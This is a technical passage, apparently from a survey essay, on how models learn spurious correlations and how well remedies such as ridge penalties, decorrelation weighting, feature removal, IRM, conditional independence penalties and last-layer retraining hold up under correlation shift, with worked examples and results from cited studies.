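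A ridge penalty brings the reliance back, as it did in the earlier example with $Y = S$ and two unit-variance features. For any correlation $\rho$ and penalty $\tau$, the coefficients solve

$$(1+\tau)\,b_S + \rho\, b_V = 1, \qquad \rho\, b_S + (1+\tau)\,b_V = \rho,$$

which gives

$$b_V = \frac{\rho\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \rho^2}.$$

$b_V$ is zero if either $\rho$ or $\tau$ is zero. At $\rho = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.1$ it is 0.09/0.40 = 0.225, and the coefficient on $S$ falls from 1 to 0.725. Splitting the weight between two similar features changes the training predictions very little and cuts the sum of squared coefficients from 1 to 0.58. A heavier penalty raises $b_V$ further until $\tau = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 0.44 here. Beyond that, it shrinks both coefficients towards zero.

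For many features, Bombari and Mondelli bound $C$ with the Schur complement of the covariance matrix,

$$\Sigma_{V\mid S} = \Sigma_{VV} - \Sigma_{VS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SV},$$

where $\Sigma_{VV}$ contains the covariances among the spurious features, $\Sigma_{SV}$ those between core and spurious features, and so on. It is the covariance that remains in $V$ after the best linear prediction from $S$. With two unit-variance features it is just $1-\rho^2$. In large samples,

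$$|C| \le k\,\tau\;\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{VV}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{V\mid S})}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{V\mid S})},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues and $k$ depends only on the core features and the target. The bound loosens when the core features nearly determine some spurious direction, which makes the denominator small. It also loosens when the spurious features have one dominant direction, as a uniform background does. So correlation and scale both appear in it, and the penalty multiplies them. In the two-feature case the bound is $\tau\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\tau = 0.1$ that is 0.43 for $\rho = 0.9$, where the actual value of $C$ is 0.20, and 0.03 for $\rho = 0.5$, which is close to the actual value.

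It might seem that anyone can avoid the problem by leaving out the penalty. That works only with few enough parameters. When Bombari and Mondelli trained a wide two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs, it picked up clear spurious correlations even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a simpler model, random features, which passes the $m$ inputs through a very wide layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear activation, then fits only the final layer. What the final layer can learn depends on the inner products between examples. The linear part of the activation preserves the inner products of the original inputs. The nonlinear part makes each example slightly more similar to itself and leaves its similarity to the others almost unchanged, so it adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products. Ridge regression adds a constant in exactly the same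 place. Without any explicit penalty, the model therefore predicts like a linear ridge regression with penalty

$$\tilde\tau = \frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}\cdot\frac{m}{n},$$

where $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation and $\tilde\mu$ the rest. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and a common activation (tanh), this hidden penalty was about 0.05 and the model learned a spurious correlation. With a nearly linear activation the penalty was about 0.005, and the spurious correlation almost disappeared.

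This analysis is compatible with the case for decorrelation, which assumes a misspecified model, because the result that least squares learns no shortcut assumes a correctly specified one. The rest of the analysis supports decorrelation. Modern networks have far more parameters than the harmless case allows, and $C$ cannot exceed the largest singular value of $\Sigma_{VS}$, so if core and spurious features are uncorrelated, the ridge model learns no spurious correlation at any penalty. The analysis therefore supports only the narrower criticism that, in a correctly specified linear model, decorrelation is one of several sufficient remedies, along with reducing the penalty and whitening.

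### Shortcuts help while the correlation lasts

Analysts use penalties because they improve predictions, and some of the improvement comes from the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for ridge regression with enough examples per feature and core features that are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. As the penalty rises from zero, the error on data from the training distribution first falls and later rises, and the spurious reliance $C$ is still rising throughout the range that contains the best penalty. This is because $C$ keeps growing at least until the effective penalty reaches the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{V\mid S}$, which is never below the smallest eigenvalue of the full covariance matrix. With enough data, the error starts to rise before the penalty reaches that value. Anyone who tunes the penalty on data like the training data will therefore choose a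 model with some spurious reliance.

Their whitening test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks shows the same conflict. More whitening of the backgrounds lowered $C$ but raised the error on ordinary test pictures, because boats in the test set were still mostly on blue water and the model had lost a useful clue.

When data are scarce, a penalty can still help even after a shift. For instance, a dataset might have 20 examples in which $S$ and $V$ are each 1 or −1 and agree in 19, so their correlation is about 0.9. $Y$ is $S$ plus noise with variance 1, and the model has no intercept. Least squares estimates $b_S + b_V$ from the 19 examples where $S$ and $V$ agree and $b_S - b_V$ from the one where they differ, so the second estimate is very noisy. The table shows the average squared error on new data, excluding the noise in $Y$.

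| Method | Test correlation 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Least squares with decorrelating weights | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Ridge, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Least squares on 20 uncorrelated examples | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ridge raises the average coefficient on $V$ from 0 to 0.225, yet it halves the error when the correlation reverses, because it reduces the random part of the coefficients by more than it adds in bias. In fact 0.1 is the best penalty at every test correlation. Along a direction with variance $\lambda$ in which the true coefficient is $a$, the average squared error of the ridge coefficient is

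$$\frac{\tau^2a^2 + \sigma^2\lambda/n}{(\lambda+\tau)^2},$$

which is smallest at $\tau = \sigma^2/(na^2)$, whatever $\lambda$ is. Since $Y$ depends only on $S$, $a^2$ is 1/2 both in the direction where the features rise together and in the direction where they differ. A change in the test correlation only changes how much each direction counts.

The decorrelating weights do nothing at all here. They multiply the one mismatched example by 10, but least squares already fits that example exactly.

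Defenders of decorrelation reply that the CIFAR-10 test pictures had no shift. A model that relies on blue water to recognise boats does worse once the two no longer occur together. Bombari and Mondelli show that if the output and the target both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on data with independent core and spurious features is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-C^2}$, which is 0.04 at $C = 0.2$ and 0.4 at $C = 0.6$. The last row of the table also favours the defenders. Twenty uncorrelated examples do much better than ridge under either shift, and only slightly worse when there is no shift. But those examples have to be collected, and reweighting the old ones is no substitute. The case for ridge also weakens with more data. With 2,000 examples, the best penalty is 0.001 and the coefficient on $V$ is 0.005, so the choice matters little unless the model is misspecified.

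### Removing a spurious feature can backfire

Khani and Liang show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that deleting a spurious feature can reduce accuracy when a model has more features than examples, even if the core features determine the target completely. They study linear regression without noise, in which the target is $\theta^\top z$ and the spurious feature is $s = \beta^\top z$, so $s$ adds no information to the core features $z$. With more features than examples, many models fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

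One of their examples has the target $2z_1 + 2z_2$, the spurious feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, and a single training case. In that case $z = (1, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and the target is 2. The core model, which leaves out $s$, gives $z_1$ a coefficient of 2 and $z_2$ a coefficient of 0, because $z_2$ is 0 in the training case. The full model gives $z_1$ and $s$ a coefficient of 1 each, because this fits the case with a smaller sum of squared coefficients (2 instead of 4). Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the full model predicts $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$, which is closer to the target than $2z_1$ when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. Deleting $s$ makes the predictions worse in that range and better when $\alpha$ is below 0 or above 4.

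The general condition has the same logic. Let $w$ be the full model's coefficient on $s$, let $\theta_\perp$ and $\beta_\perp$ be the parts of $\theta$ and $\beta$ in directions that the training examples do not cover, and let $\Sigma = E[zz^\top]$ in the test data. The full model has the lower error exactly when

$$w^2\,\beta_\perp^\top\Sigma\,\beta_\perp < 2w\,\beta_\perp^\top\Sigma\,\theta_\perp.$$

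The feature $s$ helps if it makes the model extrapolate roughly correctly in directions absent from the training data. Groups of people or images vary in different directions, so deleting $s$ can help one group and hurt another.

Balanced data do not prevent this. Suppose that $s$ and the target are unrelated in both the training and the test data. The coefficient on $s$ is

$$w = \frac{\mathbf{s}^\top K\,\mathbf{y}}{1 + \mathbf{s}^\top K\,\mathbf{s}},$$

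where $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ list the training values and $K$ is the inverse of the matrix of inner products between the examples' core features. Balance makes $\mathbf{s}^\top\mathbf{y}$ zero, but it does not make $\mathbf{s}^\top K\,\mathbf{y}$ zero. For instance, take four examples, one for each combination of $s = \pm1$ and $y = \pm1$, and let their core vectors be perpendicular. Let the squared length of the core vector be 1 where $s$ and $y$ agree and 2 where they differ. Then $\mathbf{s}^\top K\,\mathbf{y} = 1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + 1 = 1$ and $\mathbf{s}^\top K\,\mathbf{s} = 3$, so $w = 1/4$. The examples with short core vectors are expensive to fit through the core features, and on those examples the shortcut happens to be right. An audit that looked only at labels and spurious attributes would find this data set perfectly balanced.

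Khani and Liang tested the idea on small neural networks with 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA. The task was to detect lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
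| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

They also trained a classifier of toxic comments on 500 examples, both with the original text and with 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", replaced by a placeholder. The replacement lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 percentage points on toxic comments and rose by 19 on non-toxic ones. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, since the same comment can be toxic about one group and harmless about another.

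When a model uses two spurious features alongside the core feature, removing one can also make it rely more on the other. In the CelebA task, a model that used both hair colour and earrings was right on 37.0% of the people who wore earrings but no lipstick, compared with 33.3% without hair colour.

These results are weaker evidence against decorrelation than they first appear. Removing $s$ from the CelebA model lowered average accuracy by one point but raised accuracy in the worst group by 26. If the four groups were equally common, so that lipstick and earrings were unrelated, removal would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. Decorrelation is meant for this kind of shift. Khani and Liang also prove that the full model always does worse than the core model if an adversary can change $s$ within its possible range for each test case. In their toxicity test, such changes reduced the full model's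 accuracy from 90.1% to 74.9%, while the core model stayed at 89.0%. The loss in average accuracy from removing $s$ shrank as they added training data. In CelebA, they could recover most of it by having the full model label 50,000 more photographs and training a core model on those labels. That core model reached 83.2%.

A defender of independence weighting can add that deleting $s$ is a different operation from weighting. Weighting aims to make $s$ independent of all the core features, whereas the balanced data above only make it independent of the label. But weighting cannot achieve this aim in Khani and Liang's setting, where $s$ is an exact function of $z$, because no weights can make a feature independent of the features that determine it.

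### Dropping one of two correlated features

Khani and Liang at least know which feature is spurious. A common rule in applied statistics requires no such knowledge: if two features have a correlation above 0.7 or so, drop one of them. Suppose that $Y = S$ and that $V$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $S$, both with variance 1. If we drop $V$, nothing can go wrong. If we drop $S$, the best prediction from the remaining feature is $0.9V$, and its squared error at a test correlation of $r$ is

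$$E(S - 0.9V)^2 = 1.81 - 1.8\,r.$$

The error is 0.19 in training, 1.81 if the correlation disappears and 3.43 if it reverses. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. Least squares on both features would have had no error in any of the three cases, and ridge with $\tau = 0.1$ would have had an error of at most 0.24. The remaining data contain no correlated features, but the model's error still rises sharply when the original correlation changes.

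One safeguard is to keep whichever feature predicts the target better, but measurement error can lead to the wrong choice. Here $S$ is the better predictor, but if we observe it with added noise of variance 0.5, its correlation with $Y$ is 0.82, and we would keep $V$ instead.

Ecologists routinely face this problem when they use present-day records to predict where a species could live in another region or a later climate, where temperature and rainfall may no longer be correlated. Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2013), in *Collinearity*, compared 23 methods on 4,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 features, 20 of them in four correlated clusters. The correlations in the test data were the same as in the training data, stronger, weaker, different only at high values, or absent.

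When Dormann and colleagues gave a regression the true formula and let it estimate only the coefficients, its predictions were nearly perfect however the correlations changed, as Bombari and Mondelli's theorem would suggest. All the methods that had to find the formula got worse when the correlations changed substantially. Ridge regression and the simple rule of keeping the better predictor from each pair correlated above 0.7 were among the best. Principal component regression, which replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, did no better than ordinary regression under strong collinearity. Dormann and colleagues' own reweighting method, which gives less weight to the data points that contribute most to the correlation, was only slightly better than ordinary regression, probably because the correlations ran through the whole sample and did not come from a few outliers.

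The simple rule may have succeeded partly because of how the simulations were designed. In four of the five formulas, at most one feature per cluster affected the target, so there was usually a single right answer for the rule to find. The simulations also don't test the defenders' main premise. Ordinary regression started from all linear, quadratic and pairwise product terms, which cover every true formula, so its failures came from choosing and estimating terms, not from being unable to represent the true formula.

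Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, modelled 31 mammal species in North America and Australia with Maxent, a popular program that estimates where a species can live from recorded sightings and climate data. For each species they drew small sets of climate variables at random, either freely or with no correlation above 0.7, and tested the models both within the training area and in a separate one. Accuracy was clearly lower in the separate area, but avoiding correlated variables made no measurable difference in either case. Lower accuracy was associated with larger changes in correlations between the two areas, which they call collinearity shift, and with less familiar climates.

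Their explanation is that Maxent already limits the influence of redundant variables, and that low correlation in training does not guarantee a small shift. A pair of variables correlated at 0.2 in one region may be correlated at 0.8 in the next. They make the same objection to principal components, which are uncorrelated only in the region used to compute them. But they picked variables at random, so neither strategy favoured the variables that matter to the animal. Low correlation by itself did not help in this comparison, but a better-informed choice of variables might have.

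*Days of Future Passed*, a study of tick distributions, reports a similar failure over time. Its Maxent models fitted the calibration period well but forecast later decades poorly. The study attributes the poor forecasts to changing correlations among climate variables, but did not test this interpretation separately.

One later simulation supports the defenders of decorrelation. In *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, Chen, Liang and Feng trained models at low, medium and high correlations, then tested them on data in which the correlation between two features ranged from 0.9 to −0.9. Prediction errors roughly doubled once the correlation had changed by more than 0.9. The same shift did much more damage to models trained on highly correlated features, so low correlation in training did offer protection. But the absolute increase in error can be small.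 Their regressions included all the right terms, so the shift could magnify only the random error in the coefficients. In the two-feature example with 20 cases, moving the correlation from 0.9 to 0 multiplies the root-mean-square prediction error from this source by 2.3. With 1,000 cases and the noise level Chen and colleagues used, it rises from about 0.02 to 0.05, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Random forests had larger errors than the regressions throughout.

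Dormann and colleagues advise against predicting under new correlations unless a strong understanding of the mechanism supports the model. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring the collinearity shift and reporting it with the forecast. Measuring the shift requires only the features in the new region, not observations of the target, so an analyst can do it before deciding whether decorrelation is worthwhile.

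## When the label produces the shortcut: which dependence has to be removed

Comparing the features in two regions is informative only if the target depends on the features, taken together, in the same way in both. Independence weighting makes the same assumption. The assumption is natural when the features cause the target, as when climate determines where an animal can live. In many classification tasks, though, the label causes the features. A disease produces the shadow on an X-ray, and a viewer's opinion of a film produces the words of a review. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the scanner leaves a mark on the image. The mark then helps a doctor predict the disease even after studying the shadow, because the shadow leaves some doubt. At a hospital that uses the scanner differently, the same image implies a different probability of disease.

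### Feature weights leave this shortcut in place

Let the label $Y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature $C$ agrees with the label 80% of the time and a shortcut $V$ 90% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent, so an error in one says nothing about an error in the other. Then $E[CY] = 0.6$, $E[VY] = 0.8$ and $E[CV] = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and the least-squares coefficients are

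$$b_C = \frac{0.6 - 0.48 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.48^2} = 0.28, \qquad b_V = \frac{0.8 - 0.48 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.48^2} = 0.67.$$

Because $b_V$ is larger, the sign of the prediction always follows $V$. The classifier is right 90% of the time in training, but its accuracy falls to 10% if the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

$C$ and $V$ agree in 74% of the examples, so independence weighting gives those examples a weight of 0.68 and the rest a weight of 1.92, which makes $C$ and $V$ independent. The coefficients are still 0.28 and 0.67, because the expected label is exactly $0.28\,C + 0.67\,V$ for all four combinations of $C$ and $V$, and weights that depend only on $C$ and $V$ cannot change it. The linear model has no misspecification for the weights to correct. The weights do weaken both features' relation to the label, but they weaken the core feature's more. Its agreement with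 the label falls from 80% to 64%, while the shortcut's falls from 90% to 83%.

The theorem about the minimal stable variable set still holds here, since $V$ adds information about the label and so belongs to that set. But the assumption of covariate shift fails, because when $C$ and $V$ both equal 1, the probability that the label is 1 falls from 97% in training to 31% after the shortcut's agreement with the label drops to 10%.

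To remove the shortcut $V$, we have to balance it against the label $Y$. Weighting examples by 0.56 where $V$ and $Y$ agree and by 5 where they disagree makes the two independent.

| Training data | Correlation of $C$ and $V$ | Coefficient on $C$ | Coefficient on $V$ | Accuracy, $V$ agrees 90% | Accuracy, $V$ agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 90% | 10% |
| $C$ and $V$ made independent | 0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 90% | 10% |
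| $Y$ and $V$ made independent | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The features are uncorrelated in both weighted data sets, but the model learns to ignore the shortcut only from the balanced one. Decorr is based on the observation that models trained on uncorrelated features cope well with correlation shift. That can be true of data sets that are balanced to begin with, even if decorrelating the features is a poor way to fix an unbalanced one. Balancing also reduces the effective sample size more, to 36%, compared with 77% for the weights that only decorrelate the features.

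How much this matters depends on how noisy the core feature is. If $C$ agreed with the label 99% of the time, its coefficient would be 0.92 and the shortcut's 0.08, and if $C$ always agreed, the shortcut would get no weight. With two features like these, the classifier's prediction matches whichever is more reliable. The covariate-shift assumption may therefore be close enough to the truth for clear photographs of birds, but it is much riskier for ambiguous X-rays.

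Kuang and colleagues, and later Liao and colleagues, avoid the difficulty in their simulations because they select examples using the stable function $f(S)$, which excludes the noise in $Y$. If they had selected on $Y$ itself, the spurious feature would also have carried information about the noise, and weights on the features could not have removed that information.

### What Decorr's theorem does and does not cover

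The theorem in the first version of Decorr is about label-generated features, so it might seem to answer this objection. To see why it holds, take one core and one spurious feature:

$$z_c = Y\mu_c + \text{noise}, \qquad z_e = Y\mu_e + \text{noise}.$$

The noise terms are independent and normal, with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Only $\mu_e$ differs between environments. With balanced labels, the covariance of the two features is $\mu_c\mu_e$. If the core feature is informative ($\mu_c \neq 0$), the features are uncorrelated only in environments where $\mu_e = 0$, which makes the spurious feature pure noise.

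One such environment is enough for IRM. Suppose a model combines the features into a score $s = a z_c + b z_e$. The log-odds of the label given the score are

$$\frac{2\,(a\mu_c + b\mu_e)}{a^2\sigma_c^2 + b^2\sigma_e^2}\; s.$$

IRM requires the slope to be the same in every environment. In the uncorrelated environment the numerator is $2a\mu_c$, so the slopes can match only if $b\mu_e = 0$ in all the others. If the shortcut is informative in any of them, $b$ must therefore be zero.

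But Decorr selects its low-correlation subset by the features alone, which leaves the distribution of $Y$ given the features unchanged. Here that property protects the shortcut. In data from a single environment, the log-odds given both features are

$$\frac{2\mu_c}{\sigma_c^2}\,z_c + \frac{2\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}\,z_e,$$

and they stay the same in every subset chosen by $z_c$ and $z_e$. A logistic regression that relies on the shortcut is therefore optimal in every subset, and IRM sees nothing to object to.

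Decorr nevertheless did fairly well in simulations of this kind, and I think the reason is that Liao and colleagues pooled several environments before applying it. One simulation is a structural equation model, a type of causal description that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. In one dimension, it is

$$x_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad y = x_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2 = y + N(0, 1),$$

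where $\sigma$ is 0.1 in one environment, 1.5 in another and 2 in a third. The cause $x_1$ is the core feature, and $x_2$ is an effect of the target. Within an environment, least squares gives $x_1$ a coefficient of $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ and $x_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.01 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.69 at $\sigma = 1.5$. The stable coefficients are 1 and 0. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficients when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have ten entries each.

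| Method | Two environments pooled | Three environments pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| IRM, random split | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| IRM, k-means | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| IRM, Decorr | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| IRM, true environments | 0.02 | 0.04 |

In the pooled data, the features help indicate which environment an example came from. If $x_1$ is far from zero, the example almost certainly does not come from the environment with $\sigma = 0.1$. In that environment, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.64 at $\sigma = 1.5$. A search for a low-correlation subset therefore tends to select examples from that environment, where $x_2$ is of little use. If all the data came from a single environment, the expected value of $y$ would be the same linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in every subset, and the error would not change.

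Colored MNIST is harder to explain. Decorr produced one environment in which the colour contradicted the label in 40% of the images and another in which it did so in 5%, a sharper contrast than the 20% and 10% in the true environments. The shortcut's relation to the label therefore changed, but only if we ignore the digit. Selecting images so that digit class and colour became independent would by itself raise the share of contradictions from 15% to about 32%, without changing the probability of the label given digit and colour. The remaining difference may mean that the selection went past independence, or that the features from the trained network contained further traces of the label. Some of the improvement had nothing to do with decorrelation, since IRM with a random split achieved 3.2 points of Decorr's 8.4-point improvement. Decorr's error also had a standard deviation of 6.2 points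 between runs.

### Two kinds of independence

If uncorrelated features are the wrong target, the alternative is to make the model's predictions independent of the spurious attribute. But there are two ways to do that. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right one depends on what causes what. They start from a stricter ideal, a predictor $f$ whose output would not change if we changed the attribute $Z$ and left everything else alone. We rarely observe the same example with two values of $Z$, so they derive conditions that such a predictor must satisfy in ordinary data:

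- If the label causes the features, predictions must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.
- If the features cause the label and a hidden common cause links $Y$ to $Z$, predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall, written $f(X) \perp Z$.
- If the features cause the label and the link comes from how the examples were selected, the condition is again $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, provided that $Z$ has no other connection with the label.

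The two conditions usually conflict. In the 80%/90% example, the core feature $C$ is independent of the shortcut given the label, but its overall correlation with the shortcut is 0.48. Requiring overall independence would therefore rule out $C$, the predictor we want. A classifier would have to predict 1 equally often when $V = 1$ and when $V = -1$, even though the label is 1 in 90% of the first cases and 10% of the second. The best classifier that does so is right 57% of the time on the training distribution, compared with 80% for following $C$.

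Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions on the language model BERT by adding a penalty for violating one or the other. In one test, the model had to tell from a product review whether the product was clothing, and the shortcut was whether the review was positive. The product determines the text, so the label causes the features. They swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews to measure how much the predictions changed. The conditional penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps, while the unconditional one made it more sensitive. In another test, the model had to predict whether readers would find a review helpful. Here the text causes the label, and the unconditional penalty gave higher accuracy under shift than the conditional one. On MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and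 the unconditional one did not improve it.

Even the right independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. If the input contains a random sign $N$, unrelated to anything else, the product $NV$ is independent of $V$ whatever the label, but it flips whenever $V$ does. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, conclude that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a predictor is to being counterfactually invariant. In the experiments by Veitch and colleagues, the penalty reduced sensitivity to the attribute, which suggests that trained models do not usually encode it in this way.

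### Conditional independence inside a representation

The same conflict arises when a network has to represent several attributes at once. Representation learning often aims for disentanglement, where separate parts of the representation encode separate attributes, and often pursues it by making those parts independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves that this must fail if the attributes are correlated. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the attributes and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the parts that should encode them. Correlated attributes share information, so if $z_1$ determined $s_1$ and $z_2$ determined $s_2$, the two parts would share at least as much. Independent parts share none, so at least one of them must lose information about its attribute.

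Funke and colleagues measure shared information with mutual information, $I(z_1; z_2)$, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Instead of $I(z_1; z_2) = 0$, they require

$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_2) = 0.$$

Each part then gives no additional information about the other once one of the attributes is known. The parts may be correlated, but only because the attributes are.

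In a linear example, two normally distributed attributes, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and we observe each with independent noise. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results match 0.1.) Ordinary regression estimates $s_1$ as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other, because the second measurement helps average out the noise as long as the attributes stay correlated. Requiring $z_1$ and $z_2$ to be independent means whitening the measurements. Whitening would not change the estimates from ordinary regression, but it does here because each estimate may use only one whitened coordinate. The estimate of $s_1$ becomes 1.07 times its own measurement *minus* 0.46 times the other. With conditional independence, the estimate of each attribute uses only its own measurement. The table shows the share of variance that each solution explains.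 The last column follows from the same formulas.

| Requirement | Correlation 0.8 (training) | 0 | −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary regression) | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ independent | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Independent given each attribute | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Enforcing conditional independence lowers training performance by one percentage point and removes the effect of the shift. Enforcing unconditional independence is worse than doing nothing at every correlation shown. The advantage of conditional independence over ordinary regression is greatest when the correlation is strong and the noise is moderate. With little noise, a model can predict well without the shortcut.

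For a neural network there is no such formula, so Funke and colleagues use adversarial training:

1. Take the training images that share a value of one attribute, such as all the smiling faces.
2. Exchange the rest of their representations at random, keeping the part that encodes smiling in place.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the exchanged representations from the real ones.
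4. Train the main network to make them indistinguishable.

They first tried this on images of two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8 and partly hidden by grey patches. In training the digits usually matched, so when one was hard to recognise, a network could predict it from the other. When the correlation changed, accuracy fell with ordinary training or unconditional independence but stayed about the same with conditional independence.

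The next test used CelebA photographs, selected so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not, with a correlation of 0.8. The network had to recognise both attributes. These are its error rates on data with the training correlation:

| Requirement | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
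| Unconditional independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

If we weight the four groups equally, as in a test set with no correlation, the average error is 23% for ordinary training, 22% for unconditional independence and 16% for conditional independence. If we weight them as in the training data, assuming that each attribute is evenly split, the errors are about 8%, 25% and 10%, in the same order. Unconditional independence mostly moves errors from the rare groups to the common ones. Conditional independence reduces the average error under a shift but raises it by about two points when there is no shift. A gap between common and rare groups remains, so the networks did not meet the requirement perfectly. They were also very small, with three layers of 50 units.

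The method needs labels for the attributes, which must be discrete, though not every image needs every label. In a version of the CelebA test, conditional independence kept its advantage under shift as Funke and colleagues reduced the labels to 5% for each attribute. The method also takes more compute as the number of attributes and values grows.

In reinforcement learning, the history of an episode can replace the labels. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) make each feature independent of the others given its own past values and the agent's past actions. A guarantee would require conditioning on the whole history, but they use only the previous time step to keep the task manageable. They trained simulated robots on images in which an object's colour was correlated with a property such as the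 position of a joint. After the correlation changed, their agents earned on average 77% more reward than agents trained with the same base algorithm alone.

### What each remedy has to know

None of these methods discovers the shortcut by itself, because training data from a single environment cannot show which feature is spurious. If $V$ were the core feature in the 80%/90% example and $C$ the shortcut, the data would be the same, so a method that correctly drops $V$ in our example would wrongly drop it in that case. *ZIN* (2022) proves that, in general, no method can identify the invariant features without some information about environments. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* does not use environment labels, but its result is consistent with this because its proof assumes added conditions on the data, which supply the missing information. It builds the environments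 from attributes that are independent of the target, and our example has no such attribute because both features depend on the label.

If the shortcut's reliability differs between environments, it is enough to know which environment each example came from, and nobody has to say which feature is spurious. Suppose $V$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A regression on both features gives $C$ and $V$ coefficients of 0.28 and 0.67 in the first environment, and 0.53 and 0.27 in the second. A regression on $V$ alone gives 0.8 and 0.4. Only the regression on $C$ alone gives the same coefficient, 0.6, in both. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) makes this point about its own example, and it is the idea behind IRM.

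Attribute labels are more demanding and give the most direct control.

| What the analyst knows | Methods | Result in the 80%/90% example |
|---|---|---|
| Features and label only | Ordinary training, independence weighting | The shortcut decides |
| Also the environment of each example | IRM | Removes the shortcut if its reliability varies |
| Also the spurious attribute of each example | Conditional penalties, group balancing | Removes the shortcut |

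Group balancing gives every combination of label and attribute equal weight, as in the last row of the earlier table. Once $Y$ and $V$ are independent, the two conditions of Veitch and colleagues no longer conflict, because a predictor that is independent of $V$ given the label is then independent of it overall. (As Khani and Liang showed, balance alone does not guarantee that a model with more features than examples will ignore the shortcut.)

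Balancing a whole training set discards most of it. A balanced subset of Waterbirds would have only 224 pictures, four times the size of the smallest group. DFR, the method that Holstege and colleagues combined with whitening, avoids this by balancing only at the last step. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network on all the data, freeze everything except the final linear layer, and retrain that layer on a small held-out set with equal groups. This works if the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. To check, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. DFR matched or beat the best methods of its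 time. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still described last-layer retraining as the state of the art.

There was some doubt about why last-layer retraining works, since it sometimes helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) report experiments that did not support their first hypothesis, that fresh data steer the last layer towards a more robust max-margin classifier. The last layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual training, and the size of the margin predicted group accuracy poorly. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave significant gains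 over ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, so exactly equal groups are not always best.

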